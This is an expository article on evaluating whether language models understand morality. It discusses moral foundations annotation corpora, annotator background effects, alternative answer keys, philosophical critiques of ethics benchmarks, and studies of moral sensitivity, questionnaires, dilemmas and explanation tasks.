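The Reddit annotators were liberal too, and their families were richer than the average American family, according to Trager and colleagues. The team also recorded each annotator's age, gender, sexual orientation, religion and first language, and shares these details on request. They warn in a disclaimer that the dataset doesn't represent the moral concerns of the world's population.

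The news annotators still leaned slightly left after the team matched them to the US population by party and gender, but the team found that this made no significant difference to the highlights. That is less reassuring for a test that uses single passages than for a dictionary, because even if the annotators are balanced overall, each passage has only one reader, who may not be representative of the group.

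### The abortion sentence

A label can depend on who seems to have written the text. The message about abortion in the Twitter coding guide reads in full, "Everything that is going on with abortion these days is reprehensible." It is probably an appeal to fairness if a secular liberal wrote it, and to sanctity if a conservative Christian did.

An annotator who follows the guide has to choose a foundation, but "reprehensible" expresses only disapproval, and neither guess about the writer meets the guide's standard. The annotator will probably choose by imagining a typical person who would say this.

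Different groups of annotators may imagine different people. Suppose 80% of one group would guess fairness and 20% sanctity, while those percentages are reversed in a second group. Three annotators from the first group would produce a majority for fairness about 90% of the time, and three from the second would produce a majority for sanctity just as often. The answer key would look equally definite in both cases.

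It isn't clear how politics would affect the guess. A liberal student might assume the writer shares their concerns, or might associate the word "reprehensible" with opponents of abortion and choose sanctity.

The Reddit guide repeats the example, with equality in place of fairness, and handles it better. It lets annotators record that they are not confident, partly for texts where two foundations seem equally present and nothing can settle which to choose. Annotators could also reasonably choose thin morality. But a researcher who uses only the final labels won't see where annotators recorded low confidence.

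### Does an annotator's background change the labels?

Hoover and colleagues thought an annotator's politics would hardly affect how they label restaurant reviews but could substantially affect how they label moral values in political tweets. They had not tested this. Only two of their own annotators, both students, were right of centre, which is too few to distinguish an effect of conservatism from those two people's habits.

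Weber and colleagues found that annotators with similar politics agreed more. This is direct but weak evidence that annotators' politics affect their labels, because political similarity explained little of the variation in agreement.

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger study of a related judgment, offensiveness. In *D3CODE*, 4,309 people in 21 countries rated how offensive 4,554 English social media comments were and filled in a newer version of the moral foundations questionnaire. The researchers grouped the participants by region, and separately by moral values, and compared agreement within each group with agreement between its members and everyone else.

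In six of the eight regions, people agreed significantly more with each other than with outsiders. Only one of the six groups based on moral values showed the same pattern. Some comments split the regions evenly, including one that asked whether growing American support for things like abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Most people found it offensive in North America, Latin America, the Arab countries and the region around India, but not in Western Europe, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa or the region around China.

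Still, the researchers could infer little about any one annotator from their region. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, reliability was .09 to .14 among annotators from the same region and .09 to .11 between annotators from a region and those outside it. Two people from the same region disagreed almost as much as two people from different regions, so a panel with one annotator from each of the eight regions would not capture eight regional views.

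Offensiveness is also distinct from moral content. Two people can disagree about whether the comment on God's law is offensive and agree that it appeals to sanctity. Davani and colleagues included 500 comments that a classifier trained on the Twitter corpus had identified as moral, and raters from different regions disagreed least about those. But the researchers had picked every other comment either because earlier raters were likely to disagree about it or because it mentioned a group such as Muslims or transgender people, so the comparison set was unusually divisive.

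### Predicting one annotator at a time

If annotators differ in stable ways, a classifier that knows who is labelling should predict the labels better. *Learning Moral Diversity* tests this on the Twitter corpus. For each foundation, a classifier based on BERT gives a tweet three scores, for virtue, vice and absent, and chooses the highest. The researchers then added information about the annotator in two ways:

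- The simple version adds three learned numbers per annotator to the three scores. Someone who often sees harm gets a positive number for the vice pole of care, whatever the tweet is about.
- The full version gives each annotator their own set of weights for turning the features of a tweet into scores, so two annotators can react differently to the same wording.

These are the average F1 scores for predicting individual labels:

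| Foundation | Annotator unknown | Simple version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Fairness | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Loyalty | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Authority | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Sanctity | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Much of what the simple version learns is probably how freely each annotator uses each label. When the researchers replaced its learned numbers with ones based on how often each annotator used each label, the simple version did about as well. These habits vary by foundation. Two annotators both favoured harm over care, but one marked the virtue pole of fairness often and the other rarely.

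The full version's larger gains suggest that people also differ in what they respond to. But some groups of annotators never labelled any of the same tweets, so an annotator's identity also carries information about the topic, and part of the gain may come from that.

The gains were largest for sanctity and authority, which conservatives endorse more than liberals do, and the researchers see a parallel with that political divide. They could not check whether politics was the cause, because they had no access to the annotators' backgrounds. They also cite Orlikowski and colleagues, who found that improvements in such models often come from learning individual habits rather than patterns shared by a demographic group. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) likewise learns a separate representation of each annotator from their labels.

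Prompted models gain less from seeing an annotator's own labels. Trager and colleagues call their experiment with individual Reddit annotators inconclusive in an appendix, but in the main text they report modest gains, mostly for annotators who often disagree with the majority. The results for gpt-oss-20b fit the main text's description. When prompted with the coding guide's definitions, the model did worst at predicting one annotator's labels, with an average F1 of 0.28. Using 20 of that annotator's own labels as examples raised the score to 0.32. For the other five annotators, the definitions worked better than the examples.

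### Beyond American English

All three main corpora are in English, and most of their texts are about American life and politics. The largest exception is the set of Reddit comments about French politics, but those came from English-language forums, and students in California labelled them. The students may have known too little about French politics, which would help explain the low agreement that led Bulla and colleagues to drop these comments. But moral labels are also rarer in these comments, and rare labels are harder to agree on reliably. About 5% of them are labelled care, compared with 22% of the comments about everyday life.

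*The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* covers 25,671 Chinese posts on topics that include animal protection, house prices and the Hangzhou Asian Games. Its creators doubt that English corpora can substitute for Chinese ones. They write that Chinese speakers often express feelings indirectly, to save face and avoid conflict, and that Weibo's strict moderation encourages hints and discourages angry political posts. A classifier that relies on blunt moral words would miss much of this indirect expression.

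The labelling also differed. Three trained undergraduates labelled the posts and discussed their disagreements until they agreed, and the team kept only the most important label for each post. Kappa reached .92 for animal protection, higher than for any topic in the Twitter corpus, but the discussions may have raised it. The annotators used the same ten categories as the American students, so the corpus can show how Chinese readers apply moral foundations theory, but not whether they would have sorted moral concerns that way on their own.

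The Weibo team tested three prompted models. GPT-4 had an overall F1 of 0.60, Llama 3 had 0.56, and Qwen 2, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 0.38. When Qwen 2 applied a label, it was right more often than the other two models, with a precision of 0.75, but it found only 32% of the positives. A model's country of origin seems to be a poor guide to whether it will match annotators from that country. All three models are now old. The team did not test a classifier trained on English tweets, so the results don't show how well one would work on Weibo posts.

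Other non-English sets, such as the one by Trager and colleagues in four languages, are smaller. Translating the English corpora is cheaper than collecting new ones, and Skórski argues that machine translation preserves moral meaning. Even if it does, a Reddit comment about the US Senate keeps its American subject when translated into Polish, and its label still comes from a student in California. Testing a model on such translations would reveal little about how Poles read moral language, though it could show that the model can read Polish.

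### Is the answer key unfair to some readers?

A model could lose points for reading a text as a conservative or a non-American would. The Reddit coding guide discusses the sentence "We have endured too much!", which might express loyalty. If the writer adds the hashtag #BLM, annotators may also mark care or equality, because Black Lives Matter is concerned with harm and systematic inequality. Someone who sees the movement mainly as an attack on the police might mark authority instead, and a model that did the same would probably be marked wrong.

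The usual reply is that the annotators' own beliefs shouldn't matter, because the task is to identify what a text expresses. This works well for the hashtag #BLM. People who write it are generally protesting against harm and inequality, and a critic of the movement can recognise that. Similarly, the Reddit guide assigns the authority label to a tweet saying that illegal immigrants must "obey the law", and a student who finds the tweet repugnant can still see that it appeals to authority. A reader who let their own politics decide either label would be doing the task badly, and a model that made the same mistake should be marked wrong.

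The reply is much weaker for the abortion sentence, because the text doesn't say which concern the writer has. Annotators have to guess it from what they know about people, which depends on whom they have met. A model can then lose a point for a reasonable guess, or gain one only because its guess matches the students'. Background could also affect what people notice. A person who seldom thinks about sanctity may miss a faint appeal to it that a religious reader would catch, even though both are trying to report what the text expresses.

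Adding annotators from a wider range of backgrounds would help with gaps like these, but it could also bring in more hostile readings. If most members of a group believe their opponents only want to cause disorder, the group's majority label for those opponents' tweets will be unfair to the writers. Researchers could check for this by collecting posts from people who agree to say which concerns they meant. Hoover and colleagues note that annotators rarely have access to the writer, but a few hundred such posts would show which groups of readers understand people unlike themselves, and which models identify writers' concerns correctly.

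### Scoring against more than one key

Researchers who prefer a graded key to a yes-or-no one need a way to compare it with a model's probabilities. A common measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

Here P is the spread of human labels, Q is the model's prediction, and KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P log(P / M) measures how far P is from M, the average of P and Q. If half the annotators see fairness in the abortion sentence and the model gives it a probability of 50%, the divergence is 0. If the model gives it a probability of 100%, the divergence is about 0.31 (with base-2 logarithms). But if ten of 13 annotators lean left, the spread of their labels still mostly reflects liberal opinion.

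Another approach is to score the model against each annotator separately. Van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, did this with TinyBERT, a very small classifier, on the virtue pole of care in the Twitter corpus. Following the philosopher John Rawls, who judged a society by how its worst-off members fare, they reported the average score for the 10% of annotators whose labels the classifier predicted worst. They also tried training the classifier on fewer labels, choosing for each tweet an annotator who tended to give whichever label was rarer so far.

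| Training labels | F1 against the majority | Average F1 against single annotators | F1 for the worst-predicted tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All available | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Chosen to include minority views | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.42 |

A model can thus score 0.81 against the majority label and 0.51 against the people who made up that majority. Some of the gap comes from careless or inconsistent labels, which a majority vote smooths out. The last column is also less certain than it looks, because several training methods gave identical figures for the worst-predicted annotators. This suggests that those people labelled very few of the test tweets.

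Researchers could answer the fairness question more directly by making one answer key from conservatives' labels and another from liberals', or one for each country, and reporting the model's score on each. The existing corpora can't support this. The 13 Twitter annotators included two students right of centre. If three annotators had been chosen at random for each tweet, about 58% of tweets would have no label from either student, and only 4% would have labels from both.

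The data would be expensive. Davani and colleagues collected at least three labels per comment from each of eight regions, or at least 24 in all. Doing the same for the whole Twitter corpus would take about 840,000 labels, more than six times as many as it has. With only three labels per group, each group's key would also be unreliable for any single text. And it would be hard to give thousands of people the training the students had. Davani and colleagues' participants finished in a median of 13 minutes, and half of them didn't get a definition of offensive language.

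*Cost-Efficient Subjective Task Annotation and Modeling through Few-Shot Annotator Adaptation* (Golazizian, Omrani and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to model many people with fewer labels. The method trains a classifier on a small group of annotators, then adapts it to each new person using a few of that person's labels. On two datasets, one of them a new set of 2,000 Reddit posts with 24 annotators, it predicted individuals better than earlier methods did, with as little as a quarter of the labels. This is useful for training classifiers, but the predicted labels shouldn't go into an answer key, because part of the test would again come from a model.

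A test needs far fewer texts than a training set, so the cheapest solution is probably a small set of posts with many labels each. Labeling 1,000 posts 24 times each would take 24,000 labels, less than a fifth of the number already in the Twitter corpus. Twelve liberals and twelve conservatives per post would be enough to show whether the two groups read the posts differently, and which group's labels a model's labels resemble more.

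## Does recognising moral language show moral understanding?

Suppose a model matched the labels of liberal and conservative annotators equally well. Many people would conclude that it understands morality. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. The model's labels match the labels that people gave.
2. Matching those labels requires a grasp of the moral concerns in the texts.
3. Therefore, the model understands moral content.

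The first step depends on whose labels go into the answer key and how researchers combine them. The second fails if the model relies on surface cues such as the word "filthy". But even if a model passed every check on both, the conclusion would be ambiguous. An anthropologist who can predict what will offend a village's sense of honour understands the village's morality, but may not know whether its honour code is good. Matching labels could show that a model has this kind of understanding, but it would take a further argument to show that the model understands right and wrong.

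### A post in praise of loyalty

Suppose someone posts, "Nobody in our crew told the police what happened to that boy. Brothers stick together." A perfect labeller would mark this as loyalty, which the coding guide by Hoover and colleagues associates with the feeling that it's "one for all, and all for one". Annotators should give the post this label whether they find the crew's silence shameful or admirable, and so should a program that has no view about the crew.

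To judge the crew, a reader would need to know much more, including what happened to the boy, whether the crew did it, and whether they kept quiet to protect a friend or because they were afraid of him. The boy and his family also have a claim on the crew, which the writer ignores. Even a reader who values loyalty must decide how much it matters compared with the child's injury, and then whether the crew did wrong. The label contains none of this, and an annotator would give the same one to a post about sailors who refused to leave a shipmate behind.

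A loyalty label doesn't even show that the writer values loyalty. Hoover and colleagues point out that moral language can be insincere and may reveal only the values people want to display.

The label and the moral judgment can also change independently:

| Change to the post or its background | Loyalty label | Judgment of the crew |
|---|---|---|
| It happened on a Tuesday, not a Monday | Same | Same |
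| The boy fell by accident, and the crew took him to hospital | Same | Much milder |
| The local police are known to beat suspects | Same | Perhaps milder |
| The crew killed the boy | Same | Much harsher |
| The second sentence becomes "We should have." | Probably disappears | Nearly the same, since the crew still kept quiet |

A perfect labeller could also overlook the boy, who matters most in the post. The annotator's job is to find what the writer cares about, and this writer cares about the wrong thing. The writer expresses no explicit concern for the boy, so an annotator who followed the guide would have good reason to leave care unmarked.

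### Describing morality and judging right from wrong

Critics of an earlier system, the language model Delphi, objected to a similar move from description to judgment. Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on a large collection of people's moral judgments so that it could judge everyday situations. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023), an audit of Delphi's answers on political issues, describes this approach as descriptive because the model learned ethics from those judgments and not from a moral theory.

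In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat and colleagues replied that Delphi can only approximate the moral judgments of the people whose answers it learned from. They also found that its training data included judgments that weren't about morality. Quoting another scholar, they wrote that ethical inquiry is "not a test to be passed or a culture to be interrogated". They considered Delphi more normative than descriptive, which seems fair, because a user who asks whether an act is wrong and gets the answer "it's wrong" has received a moral judgment, whatever the developers intended.

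A model that labels the crew's post as loyalty makes no moral judgement about it, so most of this criticism doesn't apply. It does apply when researchers present the model's score as evidence of moral understanding, because the score only measures agreement with a group of people.

Kilov and colleagues compare the problem to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer maths questions. It would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger, so it would be bad at maths despite being an excellent model of people. Labelling differs because there is no correct answer to whether readers see loyalty in a post apart from what readers see. It therefore mostly requires predicting readers well, which is not most of what ethics requires.

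### Is there a right answer to test against?

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for whether an AI system is ethical. By a benchmark they mean a dataset combined with a way of scoring models on it. Their main example is the Moral Machine experiment, an online game in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The argument goes roughly as follows:

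1. The players' choices describe what people say they would do. They don't show what a car ought to do.
2. A model scored against those choices is therefore scored on its agreement with average opinion, which is only a proxy for being ethical.
3. A real ethics benchmark would need answers that are morally correct. Anyone who builds one must assume that moral facts exist and that we can know them, and philosophers dispute both.
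4. Even if there are moral facts, no dataset can cover all the rare situations that a system will meet in the world.

On the third step, they mention emotivists, who think moral claims express feelings and are neither true nor false, and error theorists, who think all moral claims are false.

Foundation labels require only that people talk about morality in ways that others can recognise, so they don't depend on there being moral facts. An error theorist, who believes there are no moral facts, could still label the crew's post well, just as an atheist can recognise a prayer. But LaCroix and Luccioni's point about proxies applies fully to anyone who treats a labelling score as a measure of ethics, and their point about rare situations applies in part, since the Twitter corpus covers only seven topics.

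Their third step seems too strong even for tests of moral judgment. We can criticise a model for contradicting itself, or for ignoring an injured child, without first settling whether moral facts exist. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar suggest something similar in *Beyond Verdicts*. They surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compared the models' answers with a reference standard. They think that, except in extreme cases, moral questions have no ground truth that a test could use. Instead, they would ask whether a model's verdicts fall within a reasonable range, whether it gives adequate reasons for them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable.

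Snoswell and colleagues also warn that combining people's judgments can produce inconsistent results. Suppose three people agree that the council with the filthy water did wrong only if it knew about the problem and could have shut off the supply. The first person believes both, the second believes only that the council knew, and the third only that it could have acted. A majority accepts each claim, but only the first person concludes that the council did wrong.

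Something similar can happen with foundation labels. If one annotator marks the crew's post as loyalty, another as harm and a third as subversion, all three agree that it is moral, but no foundation has a majority. The post would then be listed in the answer key as moral but under no foundation.

### Performance and competence

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities set out a roadmap for testing moral competence. According to UAB Reporter, they distinguish moral competence from moral performance. A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and it is competent if it also bases them on the morally relevant considerations.

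The distinction matters because models can perform well for poor reasons. They were probably trained on the standard test questions and the commentary on them, and they are good at producing answers people want to hear. They can also be brittle. In one case the group describes, models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they were asked to write a short reply or pick from a list.

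The group recommends asking new questions in many versions, varying both details that matter morally and details that don't. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if you are planning a surprise party. A competent model should change its judgement when the party is added, but not when only the day of the week changes.

Researchers can use the same method on labelling, but only to find out whether a model applies the label for good reasons. In the table about the crew, the changes that matter most to the moral judgment do not change the label. A model that labelled every version correctly would show that it recognises appeals to loyalty, but not whether it rates a killing as worse than an accident.

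Some definitions of competence require much more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that current models have no moral competence if the term is reserved for agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others. On that definition, neither labels nor any other written answers could establish competence.

A defender of the labels can reasonably say that a test of moral understanding doesn't have to test behaviour. Snoswell and colleagues distinguish the ability to understand moral concepts and reasons from the ability to act on them, and think that current models are far better at the first. People often know what is right and do something else, and we don't usually say that they failed to understand. The philosopher Joshua May, who worked on the roadmap, doubts that today's systems are morally competent but thinks future ones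 might be, and sees this as a reason to develop better tests.

### What a failure would show

Even if success proves little, a failure could be informative. In the 1980s, the psychologist James Rest divided moral behaviour into four components:

- **Moral sensitivity:** noticing that a situation raises a moral issue and whom it affects.
- **Moral judgment:** working out which action is right.
- **Moral motivation:** caring about doing it more than about competing goals.
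- **Moral character:** having the persistence and skill to carry it out.

Someone who never notices that a child is in danger won't weigh what they owe the child. For this reason, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) calls moral sensitivity the foundation of moral competence.

Failing a labelling test can be stronger evidence than passing one. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of models that can recognise moral concerns would pass, and that 60% of models that can't would also pass by relying on surface cues. If a model is equally likely to be either kind before the test, a pass raises the probability that it recognises moral concerns from 50% to only 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%.

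Failing the test is evidence that a model lacks moral understanding only if capable models rarely fail. If the answer key is so erratic that 40% of capable models would fail, the same share as of incapable ones, failing is not evidence either way. That is a real risk for labels such as sanctity, on which trained students often disagreed, but much less of one for a text that nearly everyone reads the same way. If a model did not label the post about children drinking filthy water as concerned with care, we would have good reason to doubt its other moral abilities.

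Labelling also differs somewhat from what Rest meant by sensitivity, because an annotator reports what a writer has expressed, while Rest was interested in how people interpret situations. A morally sensitive person who read the crew's post would worry about the boy first, and might fail the labelling test because they didn't know how the theory sorts cases.

### Picking out what matters from irrelevant detail

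Kilov and colleagues (2025) tested sensitivity more directly by giving models and people short stories about moral problems. They asked each of them to do five things:

- list the morally relevant features of the situation
- say how important each feature is
- explain why it matters
- recommend an action
- say what further information would help.

The first experiment used 12 stories from published collections. Six models answered them, as did 22 members of the public, who each answered three. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

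To turn these choices into scores, they used a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from head-to-head results. Each system gets a score β, and the probability that system i beats system j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_i − β_j))

Members of the public score 0, so a model with a positive score beats their answers more than half the time.

On these stories, no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four.

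Kilov and colleagues suspected that much of the models' success came from the stories themselves. Published stories usually leave out irrelevant details and use words that show what is at stake. One is about whether a pregnant woman should "succumb to the financial pressures" and have an abortion, and "succumb" already suggests that giving in would be weak. The stories may also have been in the models' training data.

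For the second experiment, the researchers made 12 new stories from an unpublished collection. They removed morally loaded language and hid the important facts among irrelevant ones. In one story, a cat rescue volunteer named Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a cat. The day is warm, it has rained recently, the man has a wrinkled shirt, and a train passes. The family's three children are thin and wear threadbare clothes. Ethan reports what he has seen to his boss, who tells him not to mention it to anyone else. Nobody in the story mentions neglect, so the reader has to notice it.

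This time 586 people compared the answers, which also included some written by professional philosophers. The table shows how well the models identified morally relevant features in each experiment. The percentages, calculated from the formula, are each model's estimated chance of beating the public's answer.

| Model | Published stories | New stories with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | no significant difference |
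| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Three of the six models now did significantly worse than people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash were also worse at judging how important the features were. But no model differed significantly from people at explaining why features mattered or at reaching a clear conclusion, and Gemini was better at identifying missing information. The philosophers did no better than the public on any task.

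The result fits the idea that models reason about moral features better than they find them, but the effects are modest. Even Claude, which did worst, would beat the human answer about 41% of the time. The human answers were also better than typical, because the researchers chose the best of several for each story but used each model's first answer. The researchers did this in both experiments, so it can't explain why the models' results got worse, but it means the models might have beaten an average person on the new stories too.

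Too much else changed between the experiments to blame the irrelevant details alone. The new stories were about different problems and used plainer wording. Most of the judges in the first experiment lived in the United States or Canada, while 73% of those in the second lived in the United Kingdom. GPT-4o also helped rewrite the new stories before taking the test, which may have given it an advantage. A cleaner experiment would use the same stories with and without the irrelevant details.

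### A more optimistic follow-up

The 2026 study by Kilov and colleagues makes this comparison with eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers generated 1,000 stories covering the virtue and vice poles of all five foundations, alone and in pairs. They asked the models to list the morally relevant features with and without added distractions, such as an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat history.

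To compare the two lists, the researchers turned each feature into an embedding and found the most similar feature in the other list. These similarities averaged between 0.80 and 0.86 for every model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated stories. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the researchers concluded that the moral content stayed much the same.

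This is good evidence that distractions don't completely disrupt newer models, but weaker evidence that the models still identify what matters most, because an average can hide a serious omission. Suppose a model lists ten features of Ethan's visit and, once distracted, leaves out the hungry children. If the other nine features each have a similarity of 0.9 and the missing one has 0.6, the average is still 0.87, higher than any of the eight models scored. As the researchers acknowledge, a model that gave the same generic list every time would also appear perfectly stable.

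In 2025, the researchers removed morally loaded language from the stories. For the 2026 follow-up, they instead used the news corpus's dictionary to select stories rich in moral vocabulary, and preferred the clearest examples of each foundation. The follow-up therefore shows that models can ignore distractions when the wording already points to the moral issue. It does not show whether they would notice the children in Ethan's story.

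### Explanations and new cases

Some philosophers judge understanding by what a person can do with an idea. Alison Hills, for example, holds that someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain the reason in their own words and apply it to similar cases. A yes-or-no label tests neither ability, but researchers could use labels in tests of both.

Models seem able to list the considerations that a moral explanation would draw on. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to write marking guides for 100 moral dilemmas and compared them with guides by professional philosophers. The guides by three leading models captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. But a small Llama model with eight billion parameters captured 86%, a higher share than one of the leading models did. Either listing moral considerations is fairly easy, or the language model that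 compared the guides counted matches too readily. Zhu and Lazar also leave open whether models make their judgments for the right reasons.

A model's explanation can sound good but be unrelated to how the model produced its answer. None of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed investigated whether the models' stated reasons were the real basis for their verdicts.

Labels offer a fairly simple way to test for moral understanding. Suppose a model labels the crew's post as loyalty, with the explanation that the writer puts the bond between members first. The researcher then changes the second sentence to "The boss gave an order, and we follow orders." The main concern is now authority, so the label should change if the explanation was accurate. If the model still labels the post only as loyalty, its original label probably depended on the word "crew".

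Researchers could test how a model handles new cases by inventing a custom it has never seen. The prompt might explain that families in a certain village leave a blue cup on the doorstep to show that they stand by each other, and that taking the cup inside means abandoning the other families. The model would then label the sentence "Marta took her cup in last night." Nothing in that sentence sounds moral, and having learned annotators' habits wouldn't help the model label it. A model that marked the sentence as betrayal, but left it unmarked when the prompt didn't mention the custom, would have applied the idea of loyalty to a case it could not have memorised.

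## Do other tests of moral ability give the same picture?

If labelling measures moral understanding, models that label well should also do well on other tests of it, just as people who do well on one arithmetic test usually do well on the next. Researchers use four other main kinds of test:

| Kind of test | What the model does | What researchers compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | rates moral principles, or how wrong an act is | the answers of people who took the same survey |
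| Dilemma | decides whether someone acted acceptably | the share of people who gave each verdict |
| Explanation | labels a text and picks out the words behind the label | annotators' labels and highlights |
| Graded reasoning | thinks through a hard case in writing | a marking guide by experts |

### Questionnaires

Psychologists have two main ways to measure how much people care about each foundation. One is the moral foundations questionnaire, which covers abstract considerations, such as whether someone acted unfairly. The other is a set of vignettes, in which people judge how wrong it is to do something specific, such as copying a classmate's answers in an exam.

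*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* compares 21 models from six developers with a national sample of Americans on 116 vignettes. The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people, but on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly, with the widest gap on loyalty. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average.

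A low rating for loyalty isn't a mistake, though. Someone may recognise that it is disloyal for an employee to joke with competitors about his company's bad year, and still not mind. Labelling scores don't follow the same pattern as the ratings. In the August study by Skorski and Landowska, models' accuracy averaged 84% for sanctity, 82% for loyalty and 80% for fairness. The two studies mostly tested different models, and the August answer key was based partly on the models' own labels. Still, these results give no sign that models fail to recognise the concerns they give less weight to.

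Survey answers can also conflict with each other. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) gave the questionnaire and the vignettes to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both now old models. They counted a model as a hypocrite if it endorsed a value in the abstract but didn't apply it to concrete cases. In people, questionnaire scores explain between 17% and 38% of the variation in vignette ratings, and the score for a foundation always helps to predict ratings of its violations. In the two models, questionnaire scores explained at most about 10%, and the score that predicted ratings was usually for a different foundation from the one violated. In Claude 2.1, for instance, the sanctity score predicted ratings for every foundation.

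This is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it sounds, because Nunes and colleagues treated each run of the same model as a separate person. They kept 189 runs of GPT-4 and 158 of Claude. People's scores on the two instruments correlate because people differ from one another, so a devout person tends to score high on sanctity in both. Runs of one model differ mainly by chance and by the order of the questions. A model with settled values would also show no correlation, because its runs would not differ. The runs did vary fairly systematically within each instrument, so the lack of correlation between the instruments is still odd. A more informative test would give both instruments to many different models and check whether those that endorse sanctity more also judge violations of it more harshly.

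It is also unclear what the instruments measure in a machine. Clausen and colleagues point out that psychologists designed them for the way people respond, and consider them only partly suitable for classifying language models. They also found that AI researchers rarely use the updated questionnaire, which splits fairness into equality and proportionality. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it but describes its six scales as the classic five plus liberty, so readers may need to check what any "fairness" score in the paper refers to.

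### Dilemmas

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected posts from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 verdicts, about 32 per dilemma. In one dilemma, the writer can afford to pay for a brother's graduate school but has two children to think of.

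The researchers asked each model for a verdict as many times as people had given one, then compared the two shares of "acceptable" verdicts. If 70% of people and 95% of the model's answers say "acceptable", the gap is 25 percentage points. The best single models, from OpenAI, also had an average gap of 25 points. Models came close to people when nearly everyone agreed, but the gap for OpenAI's models rose to about 34 points when people were almost evenly split.

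Much of this pattern would appear even if a model's moral judgment were as good as anyone's. A model that always sides with the majority would be 5 points off when 95% of people agree and 45 points off when 55% agree. On the evenly split dilemmas, answering at random would match the human split more closely than any of the models did. The low-consensus results therefore show that one model asked 32 times gives less varied answers than 32 people do, which doesn't mean that it judges badly.

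A "council" that drew each answer from a randomly chosen model narrowed the average gap slightly, to 22 points, probably because models disagree with one another. MINT Lab describes an earlier study of the same forum in which Llama 2 blamed the writer in 79% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared the writer in 87%. Together, the models in that study came close to the human consensus.

Russo and colleagues also sorted the reasons behind the verdicts into 60 values. People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, but the top ten made up 82% of the models' mentions and only 35% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and under 6% of people's.

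The researchers then tried to make the models' answers more varied. Before each answer, they gave the model a small set of values to weigh, drawn at random according to how often people cite each value on that topic. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and on 300 new dilemmas it fell from 24 to 11. They also tried building the sets from the moral foundations, once by having GPT-4 sort the 60 values into foundations and once by using the news corpus's dictionary. Neither version improved on the earlier methods.

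Russo and colleagues think the foundations are too broad to be useful here, and the dilemma about the brother shows why. One commenter told the writer to pay because family comes first. Another thought the writer was right to refuse, because parents owe more to their children. An annotator could mark both comments as care, or both as loyalty, although the commenters reached opposite verdicts.

The dataset has a weakness that the labelled corpora don't, which is that people judged the original posts while the models judged rewritten ones. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the posts to keep models from recognising them, and the researchers kept only the 7% that it never flagged as resembling the forum. In a check, readers of the two versions gave the same answers to questions about the main facts 86% to 92% of the time. That agreement is good, but the versions could still differ in details that could change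 a verdict.

### Picking out the words that matter

In *MFTCXplain*, Trager and colleagues asked models to decide whether a tweet was hate speech, name the moral concern, and quote the words that expressed it. The tweets come from collections of hate speech, and about half are hateful. The researchers tested Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and a version of GPT-4o, which they call GPT-4o mini when describing the experiment and GPT-4o when reporting the results.

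They scored the quoted words mainly by overlap, which is the number of words that both the model and the annotator picked, divided by the number that either picked. Suppose an annotator highlights "let our kids drink it" in the post about the council, and a model highlights "the water was filthy all summer and let our kids drink it". The model's highlight includes all five of the annotator's words, but the overlap is only 5/12, or 0.42. The models' highlights were much longer than the annotators', so their overlap scores could be low even when they included the annotators' words.

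These are Llama's results without examples in the prompt. The last column uses only the human highlight that best matches the model's.

| Language | Hate speech, F1 | Moral label, F1 | Word overlap | Word overlap, best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Italian | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Persian | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Portuguese | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

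The label scores are low even though Trager and colleagues counted a model's label as correct if it matched any of a tweet's one to three labels. They conclude that the models' explanations also align poorly with people's.

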